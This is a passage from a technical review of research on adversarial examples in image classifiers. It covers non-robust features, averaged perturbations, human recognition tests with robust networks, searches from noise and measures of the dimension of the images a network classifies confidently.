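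This pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target $t$ while keeping the other networks at the correct label $y$. A pattern that all networks associate with the target class would fool the others too, so the search avoids it. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network classified only 0.8% of the images as the target class, compared with 52.1% for normal PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations, the new network scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones.

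Engstrom and Ilyas's team replied that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features. That seems right, and Nakkiran agreed that ordinary PGD finds such features. But his results with ordinary PGD support the original claim less than the team implied. His new network scored 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbations. The network in the original experiment learned more from the invisible features, and that result evidently depends on the budget, the norm or the network design.

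Nakkiran also built a task that has no faint predictive patterns by any sensible standard. Each image is all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a deep network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. So an adversarial example can result from an accident of training, and confirming that it changes the network's answer doesn't rule this out.

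Li and colleagues questioned instead whether non-robust features should count as useful. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets with labels and with three methods that use no labels during the main training: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then fitted a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

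The comparison puts the non-robust set at somewhat of a disadvantage. Its images show one class but are labeled as another, and without labels, nothing in training favors the faint pattern over the visible object. In the robust set, the visible content matches the label. Even if non-robust features are shortcuts, a classifier trained with labels may still rely on them, and a faithful explanation of that classifier would have to include them.

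### Recovering visible patterns by averaging

The patterns may also be easier for people to recognise than they seem. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the content of a perturbation from one network is hard to recognise because the perturbation is noisy and contains only the fragments of an object that this network happened to learn. Averaging perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and assemble the fragments.

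Menn and colleagues took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and 270 standard networks. For each photograph, they made ten copies per network with slight random noise, ran an untargeted attack on every copy, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations into one. They split the resulting images into four equal sets, and twelve people labelled each set, choosing from the 20 classes. Excluding the best and worst scorer in each group, participants named the original photograph's class 80.7% of the time; guessing would give 5%. A network not used to make the perturbations scored 56.0% on the averaged ones, but only 5.5% on perturbations from a single network.

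The averaged perturbations also worked better as attacks than single-network ones. Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each value and set its size to 0.02. Four test networks correctly labelled 81.8% of the unaltered photographs, 63.3% of those with single-network perturbations and 13.2% of those with averaged ones. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) reported in an earlier version of the study, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, that random changes of the same size had no real effect.

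People recognised the original object in these perturbations, with its light and dark reversed. Adding this negative to the photograph lowers the object's contrast, an effect Menn and colleagues call masking. In the robust networks' pictures, by contrast, a new class appears. Targeted attacks did add traits of another class, such as a larger, redder crest on a hen when the target was "cock", but this effect was weaker. Between unrelated classes, such as a car and a snake, different networks made different changes, and averaging tended to cancel them out.

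To test whether the recognisable part of each perturbation is what lowers accuracy, Menn and colleagues split the perturbation along the object's outline. The part inside the outline lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%, and the part outside only to between 61% and 69%, even though the inside covered less area. This shows where the perturbation is effective, but not that the shape people recognised was the cause, because the test can't distinguish that shape from any other pattern inside the outline.

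The study is compatible with the idea that ordinary networks use non-robust features, because a small perturbation can erase a pattern whether or not people could recognise it. It weakens the claim that people can't recognise such patterns. But averaging over 270 networks mostly shows what they have in common, and it removes patterns that only one network relies on, along with the noise.

### Pieces of larger patterns

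Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call these features entangled with robust ones. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset unrelated to the object.

To test this, they trained one network on the random-target set and another on the shifted set, then tested both on images built by matching a robust network's representation. If non-robust features were separate from robust ones, the random-target network should do no better than chance on these images, and the shifted-target network should do worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the random-target network scored 21–23% and the shifted-target network scored 11–14%, for robust networks trained with budgets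 from 1/16 to 1. On small images from nine ImageNet groups, where chance is about 11%, they scored 24–31% and 22–24% respectively.

Leakage can't easily explain the shifted-target scores, so they are the better evidence. On CIFAR-10 these scores are barely above chance, and most of the support comes from the ImageNet images. Robust networks also remain sensitive to some faint patterns, so the matching search may have put a few into the test images. In further support, Springer and colleagues found that targeted adversarial examples made for a slightly robust network, with a training budget of about 1/16, fooled other standard networks far more often than those made for a standard network. The features that remain after a little adversarial training seem to be the ones that different networks share.

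A theoretical result suggests how recognisable pieces could add up to something that looks like noise. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied images that fall into $k$ clusters, each around its own pattern $\mu_j$ and each belonging to one of two classes. The patterns have length $\sqrt d$ and are at right angles to one another. They proved that gradient descent on a simple two-layer network produces neurons that respond to an average of the patterns in a class rather than to each pattern separately.

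A linear classifier shows why this is fragile. Let its weights $w$ be the sum of the patterns in one class minus the sum of those in the other. An image at the centre of a cluster then has a score of size $d$, while $w$ has length $\sqrt{kd}$, so the decision boundary is only $\sqrt{d/k}$ away. A network with a separate neuron for each pattern can withstand perturbations on the order of $\sqrt d$, which is ten times as far when $k=100$. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is $-w/k$ for an image in the positive class. It contains all 100 patterns at 1% strength each. Every one of them could be meaningful, and the sum would still look like noise. Whether real networks do this on a large scale is a conjecture. (A rival account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), points instead to superposition, the storing of more features than a network has dimensions.)

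### Why robust training makes the patterns visible

These studies suggest different reasons why perturbations become readable after adversarial training. For Ilyas and colleagues, training removes the features that people can't see. They proved a version of this for two classes with normally distributed inputs. An ordinary classifier weights each input by its class average $\mu$ divided by its variance $\sigma^2$. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks replaces the variance with

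$$\sigma_r^2 = \tfrac12\sigma^2 + \tfrac1\lambda + \sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\tfrac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows.

In the example with a strong and a faint number, ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10, so the gradient points almost entirely along the faint number, 79° away from the line between the two class averages. With $\lambda=10$ the weights become 0.84 and 0.73, and the angle shrinks to 35°. A perturbation along the gradient now moves the input more directly from a typical member of one class towards a typical member of the other. But the theorem covers only linear classifiers, and the average photograph of a dog is a blur, so this can't fully explain why ears and wings appear.

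Menn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training does within one network what they did by averaging over 270 networks. Where the loss is nearly linear, adversarial training roughly penalises the length of the gradient. Noise makes the gradient longer without improving accuracy, so training reduces the noise. The penalty also spreads weight over inputs that carry the same information. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½) give the same output, but the first pair has a length of 1 and the second has a length of 0.71. Spreading the weight fills in the missing fragments of an object. Menn and colleagues did not test this argument on robust networks.

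If features are entangled, as Springer and colleagues argue, adversarial training makes a network recognize a dog from the whole animal rather than from the texture of its nose, which an attacker can change too easily.

The accounts can all be partly true, but they differ on how much a robust network's perturbations reveal about an ordinary network. If robust training mostly removes noise, the two networks use much the same patterns and the readable pictures are a fair guide to both. If it removes predictive features, the pictures describe only the robust network. The shifted-label experiment supports the second possibility, at least for small $\ell_2$ perturbations on the networks that Ilyas and colleagues used. From this result, they warned that explanation methods that make standard networks' saliency maps look cleaner may produce a recognisable picture by hiding patterns the network uses.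 One of their examples was SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image and inspired the averaging by Menn and colleagues.

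## Whether people recognise the features in controlled tests

Menn and colleagues asked people to name what they saw in perturbations, but these came from ordinary networks. Researchers used robust networks to make pictures of one class turning into another, but only those researchers judged the pictures. A controlled test shows the images to people who don't know the target class and compares their answers with chance.

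Experimenters can run such a test in two ways. They can alter a photograph until the network's answer changes, then check whether people's answers change too. Or they can let the image change freely while holding the network's response fixed, then check whether people still see the original object.

### A pilot study with digits

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran an early test with 11 people. They made their networks robust by gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

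$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x H(x)\|_2^2 .$$

In the human test, $H$ was the loss the network would have if the correct answer were an equal mix of all ten digits. The penalty makes the network's output change more slowly as the image changes, much as adversarial training does.

They compared this network with an ordinary one and with a "distilled" one, which learns from another network's output probabilities. Targeted attacks altered images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or house numbers (SVHN) until the attacked network classified them as the target digit. Each participant saw 30 images without the original labels and typed the two digits that a reasonable classifier would most plausibly answer, or "N/A" if none seemed plausible. A random digit would match the target 10% of the time.

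| Images and measure | Ordinary | Distilled | Gradient-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten: target named first | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Handwritten: mistake "reasonable" | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: target named first | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: mistake "reasonable" | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The regularised network did best throughout, but the evidence is weak. The differences from the ordinary network in "reasonable" mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, and a mistake counted as reasonable even when the participant saw no digit. On house numbers, the ordinary network's images fooled people almost as often as the regularised network's. The attack on handwritten digits keeps changing pixels until it succeeds or reaches a limit, so it may make larger changes when a network is harder to fool. People would notice larger changes more easily, whatever features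 the network relies on. The human test did not include an adversarially trained network.

### Changing what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a larger test with better controls. They used a standard ResNet-50 and three versions trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations with budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Starting from randomly selected photographs in nine animal categories, they ran PGD both without a target and towards each of the eight other categories. The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine categories, so guessing would be right 11% of the time.

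At a budget of 30, untargeted perturbations from the network trained at 3 stopped people from naming the original category about 90% of the time. This alone doesn't show that they saw something else, because people guessing at random would miss the original category 89% of the time. The targeted result is more informative because people chose the target about 60% of the time, even though seven categories besides the original and the target were available. Those seven alternatives provide the kind of negative control that the original pictures lacked. Targeted perturbations from the standard network had no such effect.

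A budget of 30 is ten times the training budget and lets every pixel value change by about 20 levels out of 255. But two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random changes of up to 30 don't affect what people see. They also tried blending each photograph with a random one from the target category, up to the same budget, and this did not make people report the target. The search using the robust ResNet-50 evidently found more effective changes than blending, which is what a classifier that only compares distances would be expected to produce.

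In follow-up experiments, the untargeted perturbations worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Brief viewing might still exaggerate the effect, because even 800 milliseconds is too short for careful inspection. With more time, people might have noticed what remained of the original animal and identified it.

The kind of robust training mattered more. Perturbations from the networks trained at 3 and 10 reliably changed people's answers, while those from the network trained at 1 were much less effective. Perturbations from networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks also had a significantly weaker targeted effect. People were still less sensitive than networks, and perturbations needed about twice the budget to mislead them as often as they misled a second robust ResNet-50 trained from a different random start.

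If a perturbation moves a person's answer and the network's answer towards the same category, both are sensitive to it, but they may be responding to different parts of it. For example, if the perturbation adds a beak and a feathery texture, people might rely on the beak while the network relies on the texture.

### Perturbations that help people

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, reversed the usual attack by perturbing images to raise a robust network's score for the correct class. They showed 62 people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% with perturbations at an $\ell_2$ budget of 20. Three standard tools for adjusting light and contrast had no significant effect, even though they changed the images more, so the improvement did not come simply from a clearer picture.

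The network's score for the correct class also predicted which unaltered photographs people would find hard. When a correct human response was paired with an incorrect one, the photograph that received the correct response had the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative score. The link between the network and human judgement therefore extends to ordinary photographs and is not limited to images made by a search.

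A further experiment tested whether people could learn something useful from the perturbations. Participants learned to tell apart four species of moth under unfamiliar names. One group saw training images with perturbations that strengthened the correct class, with a budget that started at 8 and shrank to zero. On a final test with unaltered photographs, this group scored 58% and the control group 47%, compared with 25% for guessing. With four types of skin lesion, the scores were 45% and 38%.

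The perturbations seem to have emphasised features of real moths. In one species, they enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. But Talbot and colleagues found that moth learners who trained on easier, unaltered photographs reached 58%, so part of the benefit may come from easy examples in general. Perturbations can also simplify too much. With large budgets, they made harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hid how varied real ones are.

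### Images that a network treats as equal

A metamer is an image that differs from another one but produces nearly the same response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers of 400 photographs and asked people to name them. They recorded the activations $A$ that a photograph produced at one layer of a network. Then they started from noise and adjusted the image over 24,000 steps to minimise

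$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|},$$

where $A'$ stands for the activations of the new image. Once one layer matches closely, every later layer does too, and so does the network's answer. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues had matched representations in a similar way, but they judged the results by eye.

The metamer test involved 270 people across twelve experiments. They saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For standard networks, people could correctly categorise metamers from early layers but were near chance on those from the last layers. Many of the last-layer metamers looked like noise.

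Adversarial training made late-layer metamers significantly easier to recognise in every version that Feather and colleagues tried. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Adding a smoothness rule to the search on a standard network helped, but less than adversarial training, so smoother pictures alone don't explain the improvement. People still recognised the robust networks' late-layer metamers less well than natural photographs, and because they chose from 16 categories, they could sometimes answer correctly even when an image was badly distorted.

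Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, not statistically significant). Something about adversarial training helps people recognise metamers, but robustness itself doesn't seem to be the cause.

The metamers that people could name were mostly those that other networks could also classify. This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from quirks of individual networks, some of which adversarial training removes. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching several networks at once can produce recognisable metamers even for late layers. Menn and colleagues similarly obtained recognisable perturbations by averaging over many networks.

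If people can't name a metamer, the network's response at that layer leaves out something they need to recognise the image. It is less informative when people can name it. A network that copied its input would pass perfectly, because the only image that matched the original would be the original.

### Why a network can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose an image is described by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. A network answers "dog" when $a>0$, and a person does when $a+b>0$. For a photograph with $a=b=1$, an attack on the network lowers $a$, because $b$ doesn't affect the network's answer. Lowering $a$ by 1 changes the network's answer, and the same perturbation made twice as large also changes the person's.

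A metamer keeps $a$ at 1 and leaves $b$ free. If $b$ ends up at −5, the network still classifies the image as "dog", but the person's total is −4 and they no longer see a dog. The first test covers only directions that affect the network, so it can't detect anything that people use but the network doesn't.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) tested a single robust network, a ResNet-50 trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. They searched an image generator's outputs and asked 25 people to sort the resulting images into 12 categories. When the search maximised the robust network's score for a class, people categorised the images about as accurately as natural photographs. They were less accurate on images made the same way with a standard network.

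Tausani and colleagues then searched for images that kept a photograph's class score while differing from the photograph as much as possible. They measured the difference either in pixels or in the activations of a middle or deep layer. People recognised the robust network's images better than the standard network's in all three cases, but the advantage shrank with depth because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. The generator had learned from natural images, so it probably made all the results look more natural than an unconstrained search over pixels would have.

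### Images on which robust networks disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255. For each pair of networks, they searched BigGAN's outputs for images that one network confidently labelled a lion, for example, and the other a race car. They did this for every ordered pair of eight classes and kept the three strongest images each time, 1,008 in all. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each image.

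The four networks matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other viewers matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because viewers had only two options and the two networks behind each image always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each choice. The experiment could still have found that people consistently sided with one network, but it didn't. In a simulation, a network that predicted people's choices correctly scored at least 85.5% on the images made to challenge it.

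Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues selected images on which robust networks disagreed, so these figures don't estimate agreement on ordinary photographs. The researchers also had no way to search for images on which people would disagree in the same way.

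Reznik and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training images, and Reznik and colleagues searched far beyond that region. They also tested only networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, which had the weaker effect on people in Gaziv and colleagues' study. It is unknown whether $\ell_2$ training would have done better. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which used small images, people tended to agree with the robust network when it and a standard network gave different answers. But when two robust networks gave different answers, the images were often unrecognisable.

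Most of the images from BigGAN were easier to interpret, but even when all ten viewers chose the same label for an image, each of the four networks gave the other label about half the time. So people can agree on what an image shows and still be wrong about what the network responds to in it.

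## Images found by starting the search from noise

Reznik and colleagues searched far from any training image, but only among BigGAN's outputs, which mostly resemble photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) dropped that restriction, starting from random pixels with no perturbation budget and collecting whatever images a network labelled with high confidence. If a robust network relies on the same features as people, the images it confidently labels "dog" should look like dogs even when the search doesn't start from a photograph.

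### The set of images with a confident answer

For each class $c$, Salvatore and colleagues define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which the network gives that class with a probability above 0.9:

$$M_c = \{x \in [0,1]^d : p_c(x) > 0.9\}.$$

$M_c$ is a manifold only in a loose sense, since the word normally means a smooth surface with a fixed number of dimensions. A network's output changes continuously, so every image in $M_c$ is surrounded by slightly different images that also belong to it. Strictly speaking, the set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for any CIFAR-10 network. But it can spread much further in some directions than in others, and Salvatore and colleagues wanted to count the directions in which it spreads widely.

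They sampled the set by gradient ascent:

1. Draw every pixel value at random, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log p_c$ at the current image.
3. Take a step along the gradient and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Stop as soon as $p_c$ reaches 0.9.

This is a targeted attack without the projection step. They collected about a million images per class and estimated the dimension with the participation ratio. This takes the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ of the samples along their principal directions (perpendicular directions along which the samples vary independently, in the sense of having no correlation) and computes

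$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Suppose images have three pixels, and the samples vary equally along two directions and not at all along the third. If the variances are 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. Raising the third variance to 0.01 increases the ratio only to 2.02, whereas a strict count of dimensions would rise from 2 to 3. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 1.2, because most of the variation lies along one direction. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe the ratio as a soft count of dimensions and note that the directions it counts typically hold 70–80% of the variance.

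### What the searches found

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For photographs of a single class it was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks from RobustBench, and the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust ones. A second estimate, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, showed the same trend, with about 150 for the most robust networks and 24 for photographs. (A million samples are too few for this method in so many dimensions, so its figures for networks are lower bounds.)

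Most of the samples looked like noise, including most of those from robust networks. The exceptions came from the classes with the lowest ratios. Salvatore and colleagues show one sample per class for four networks:

| Robust accuracy | Recognisable classes (participation ratio) |
|---|---|
| 0% (standard) | none |
| 43.2% | none |
| 60.0% | dog (307), horse (289) |
| 71.1% | horse (140), dog (133), deer (80) |

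The second network resists many attacks, but its ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. So a network can be fairly robust on images close to photographs and still assign a class with high confidence to images in which nobody would see that class.

The samples from robust networks were also less like pure noise in their frequency content. Natural images have most of their power in coarse patterns, or low spatial frequencies, and power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency. Samples from standard networks had equal power at all frequencies, as random pixels do, while those from robust networks had more power in coarse patterns. This agrees with Zhang and Zhu's evidence that robust networks rely on low frequencies. But the main directions in which the samples varied overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than random directions would.

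The results for larger images were similar. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. More robust networks again had lower ratios, and their samples contained textures, patches of consistent colour and parts of objects.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. On 32 × 32 images, the ratio was about 2,650 for both cats and trucks. At full size, images that CLIP scored highly for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, and so did images it scored highly for a string of random letters. The random letters are a useful control because they describe nothing an image could show. A high score for "bedroom" on such an image is therefore poor evidence that the image contains anything CLIP would normally use to recognise a bedroom.

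Salvatore and colleagues argue from these results that the set of images a network assigns to each class is exponentially larger than the set humans would assign to it. They attribute adversarial examples to the size of the network's sets, which fill so much of the space of images that any photograph lies close to the set for every other class.

### Why noise and photographs lead to different pictures

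A search from noise and a search from a photograph both add a change to a starting image, and a viewer sees the two combined. This may be why these samples seem to conflict with the results of Santurkar and colleagues, who used a robust network to turn photographs of one class into another.

A photograph already has smooth regions, outlines and a plausible layout. A change that adds a muzzle or stripes builds on these, so even an incomplete set of dog features may look like a dog. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 per value, or 74 levels out of 255, which puts a CIFAR-10 image of noise at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 16 from flat grey. If the search reaches 0.9 after a change of length 3, the average change per value is about 14 levels, a fifth of the strength of the noise. Most viewers would then see only noise, whatever pattern the change contained.

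The distances that Salvatore and colleagues measured support this explanation. The searches barely changed the image for standard networks, but for the classes with the lowest ratios they moved it a squared distance of about 600, or a distance of roughly 24.5. Two independent noise images are typically 22.6 apart, and a noise image is only 16 from flat grey. These searches therefore moved far enough to replace the noise with something else, and the recognisable horses, dogs and deer came from such classes.

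A simple check would be to display the change without the starting noise. Averaging the samples of one class would also work, because the starting noise is independent across samples and would nearly vanish over a million of them. A consistent dog-like pattern would remain, as the patterns shared by many networks did when Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations, but patterns that appeared in different places would blur.

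However, a search that starts from noise can still produce a recognisable image. With robust networks, Engstrom and colleagues obtained recognisable images whether they started from random noise or from flat grey, and Feather and colleagues also started from noise to generate their more recognisable metamers.

Those searches ran until they closely matched a whole representation or raised a feature as far as the allotted steps allowed. Salvatore and colleagues stopped at the first image for which one probability passed a threshold. Their CIFAR-10 networks were also trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while Engstrom and colleagues used $\ell_2$ training and larger images. Any of these differences may matter. Continuing the ascent well past a probability of 0.9 on the same networks would show how much the stopping rule contributes.

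The way the search is allowed to change an image matters as well. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable pictures from CLIP without making it robust. Direct optimisation of the pixels produced the usual noise-like patterns. They then wrote the image as a sum of components at different resolutions,

$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big),$$

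where $P_r$ is an $r \times r$ image and $r$ runs from 1 to 224, and optimised all the components at once. With random shifts and added noise at each step, the search produced volcanoes, street scenes and other pictures that fitted the text.

The components change which patterns grow fastest. One value in a very coarse component affects a large area of the picture, so its gradient adds up the gradients of all the pixels in that area. The sum is large when neighbouring pixels' gradients have the same sign, but opposite signs cancel. Coarse patterns therefore grow quickly, while isolated pixel changes gain little. This preference for coarse patterns is an assumption about what images should look like, and it accounts for some of the visual appeal. But it contains no information about volcanoes, so their shape must have come from CLIP.

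So the images that match a prompt include both noise and recognisable pictures, and the search determines which kind appears. A standard network that produces noise may still have features people would recognise, and one that produces recognisable pictures may not need those features, because it may score noise just as highly. Robust training seems to remove many of the easy ways to raise the score with noise, at least near where the search starts, so a simple search is more likely to end at a recognisable picture.

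### What the measured dimension depends on

The ratio for standard networks may describe the starting noise more than the network. Chun and colleagues show that the participation ratio comes out too low when there are few samples. If every pixel is observed, the relation is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of samples}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

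For a million images of pure noise with 3,072 values each, this gives 3,063, and Salvatore and colleagues measured about 3,060 for the standard network. For noise at the size of ImageNet photographs, it gives about 130,800, and they measured just over 130,000 for the standard ResNet-50. A search that barely moved from its starting noise would produce these numbers for any network.

Suppose every search started from a random plain colour instead of noise, and again needed only a tiny change. The samples would differ mainly in their amounts of red, green and blue, so the ratio would be about 3, even though the network and its perceptual manifold had not changed.

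A ratio close to the maximum also doesn't mean that the set fills much of the space. For example, a network could confidently answer "dog" whenever a certain weighted sum of the pixel values is at least 3 above its average for noise, with weights whose squares add up to 1. On uniform noise, this sum has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the threshold is more than ten standard deviations above the average and fewer than one noise image in $10^{23}$ passes it. But a change of length about 3 can move almost any noise image past the threshold. The resulting samples still vary freely in 3,071 directions, so their ratio would be close to the maximum even though the set fills almost none of the space.

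The experiment shows that, for standard networks, an image the network classifies confidently lies very close to almost any noise image. If the same is true around photographs, that is enough to explain adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs and found that the distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely correlated with them. The further claim about exponentially many images depends on the volume of the sets, which neither the ratio nor the distance measures.

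Salvatore and colleagues treat distance as a separate prediction: the lower the dimension of a set, the further a random image should be from it. In their simplified model, the expected squared distance from noise to a $k$-dimensional set is at least $(3072-k)/6$, or about 470 when $k=250$. The measured distances did follow this trend, but the sampling method would tend to produce it anyway. A search that moves only a little leaves the variance of the starting noise almost intact, so samples can have a low ratio only if the search has moved far. The two measurements are therefore largely the same result. Distance is also closely related to robust accuracy, since a network is robust at a photograph when it gives the same answer for every image within the budget.

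*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, gives better evidence that the sets of standard networks extend in many directions. The researchers took a training image from another class, drew a random flat slice through it and searched only within that slice for an image to which the network gave at least 50% probability for the target class. They increased the dimension of the slice until the search succeeded reliably.

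The method relies on the rule that two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random plane usually hits a given line, but a random line usually misses it. If slices need 20 dimensions to hit a class in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, the class has an effective dimension of about 3,052. Fort and colleagues found effective dimensions above 3,000 for every class in a standard network, whichever starting images they used.

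However, networks that coped better with random noise and with corruptions such as blur had sets of higher dimension, not lower, as did networks trained on more data. Coping with noise and corruptions is different from resisting attacks, so both studies can be right. But a lower dimension can't be a general sign that a network has become more like people, because the dimension rose with training on more photographs, which also makes a network better at recognising objects.

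The comparison with photographs also exaggerates the gap. A network's set contains every image it classifies confidently, but the human figure comes only from photographs, and people can also recognise dogs in drawings and through a lot of noise. If photographs of a class vary equally in 10 directions, adding random noise with the same total variance raises the participation ratio to about 40. That increase is too small to explain a ratio of 3,060, but the most robust networks may be closer to people than the figures of 250 and 10 suggest.

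### The same threshold for every network

Robust networks are usually less confident than standard ones, so a threshold of 0.9 is harder for them to reach. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks with standard networks of the same designs and found that the robust ones were less confident even on unaltered images. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8, but they report that robust networks have only 60–70% confidence on photographs they label correctly, while standard networks often have at least 85%. Many photographs that a robust network labels correctly therefore lie outside its perceptual manifold.

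Changing a network's confidence can change the set of images that pass, even if its answers stay the same. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 requires one score to exceed the other by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Halving all of a network's scores doesn't change its answers, but an image now needs a difference of 4.4 in the original scores to pass. The search then has to go further from the noise, and the participation ratio will tend to fall. This effect could explain some of the trend across the 18 networks, and the recognisable horses may be exaggerated versions of what the networks need to label an ordinary photograph.

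The failed searches support the same conclusion. Salvatore and colleagues could not complete the ascent for dogs in one highly robust network or for horses in another. Dogs and horses were among the few recognisable classes in the networks whose images they showed, so the missing samples may well have been recognisable too. Setting the threshold separately for each network, for example at its median confidence on correctly labelled photographs, would make the comparison fairer and probably let these searches finish.

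## Searching for the decision boundary compared with reading the gradient

The searches from noise gave different pictures depending on where they started and when they stopped. A saliency map has neither setting because it needs only the gradient at the original image. However, it ignores how the gradient changes between that image and the nearest input that the network classifies differently, and in most image classifiers the gradient changes abruptly.

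### Regions in which a network is linear

ResNet-50 and many other image classifiers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs $z$. While the same neurons stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each class score is a linear function $w^\top x + b$ of the image $x$.

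The same formula holds for every nearby image that switches on the same neurons. Together these images form a polytope, a region with flat faces, and at each face some neuron switches on or off. The gradient equals $w$ throughout the region and may be quite different across the face. A saliency map therefore describes one region exactly and gives no information about the others. Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, point out that deep networks have so many regions that each is typically small, and even a short step along the gradient can end where that gradient no longer applies. (Networks with smoother activation functions have no sudden jumps, but their gradients can change just as much.)

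The decision boundary is also made of flat pieces, because two linear scores are equal along a flat surface. If one of these pieces crosses the region that contains the image, the gradient of the difference between the two scores is perpendicular to that piece. Otherwise, the gradient is perpendicular to the surface where the boundary would lie if the region's formula held everywhere.

### An example with two inputs

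Take a classifier with two inputs and one hidden neuron. Let $f$ be the lead of the current answer over its rival, so that the answer flips at $f=0$:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 1 - 0.2\,x_1 - 3\max(0,\;x_2-0.3).$$

At the point (0, 0), the lead is 1 and the neuron is off. The gradient is (−0.2, 0), so a saliency map assigns $x_2$ zero importance. If the gradient were the same everywhere, only raising $x_1$ would change the answer, and the boundary would be 5 away.

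Once $x_2$ exceeds 0.3, the neuron switches on and the formula becomes $f = 1.9 - 0.2x_1 - 3x_2$. The nearest point with $f=0$ is about (0.04, 0.63), only 0.63 from the start, and almost all of the change is in $x_2$. The gradient at the start is correct for very small changes but misleading about how to change the answer.

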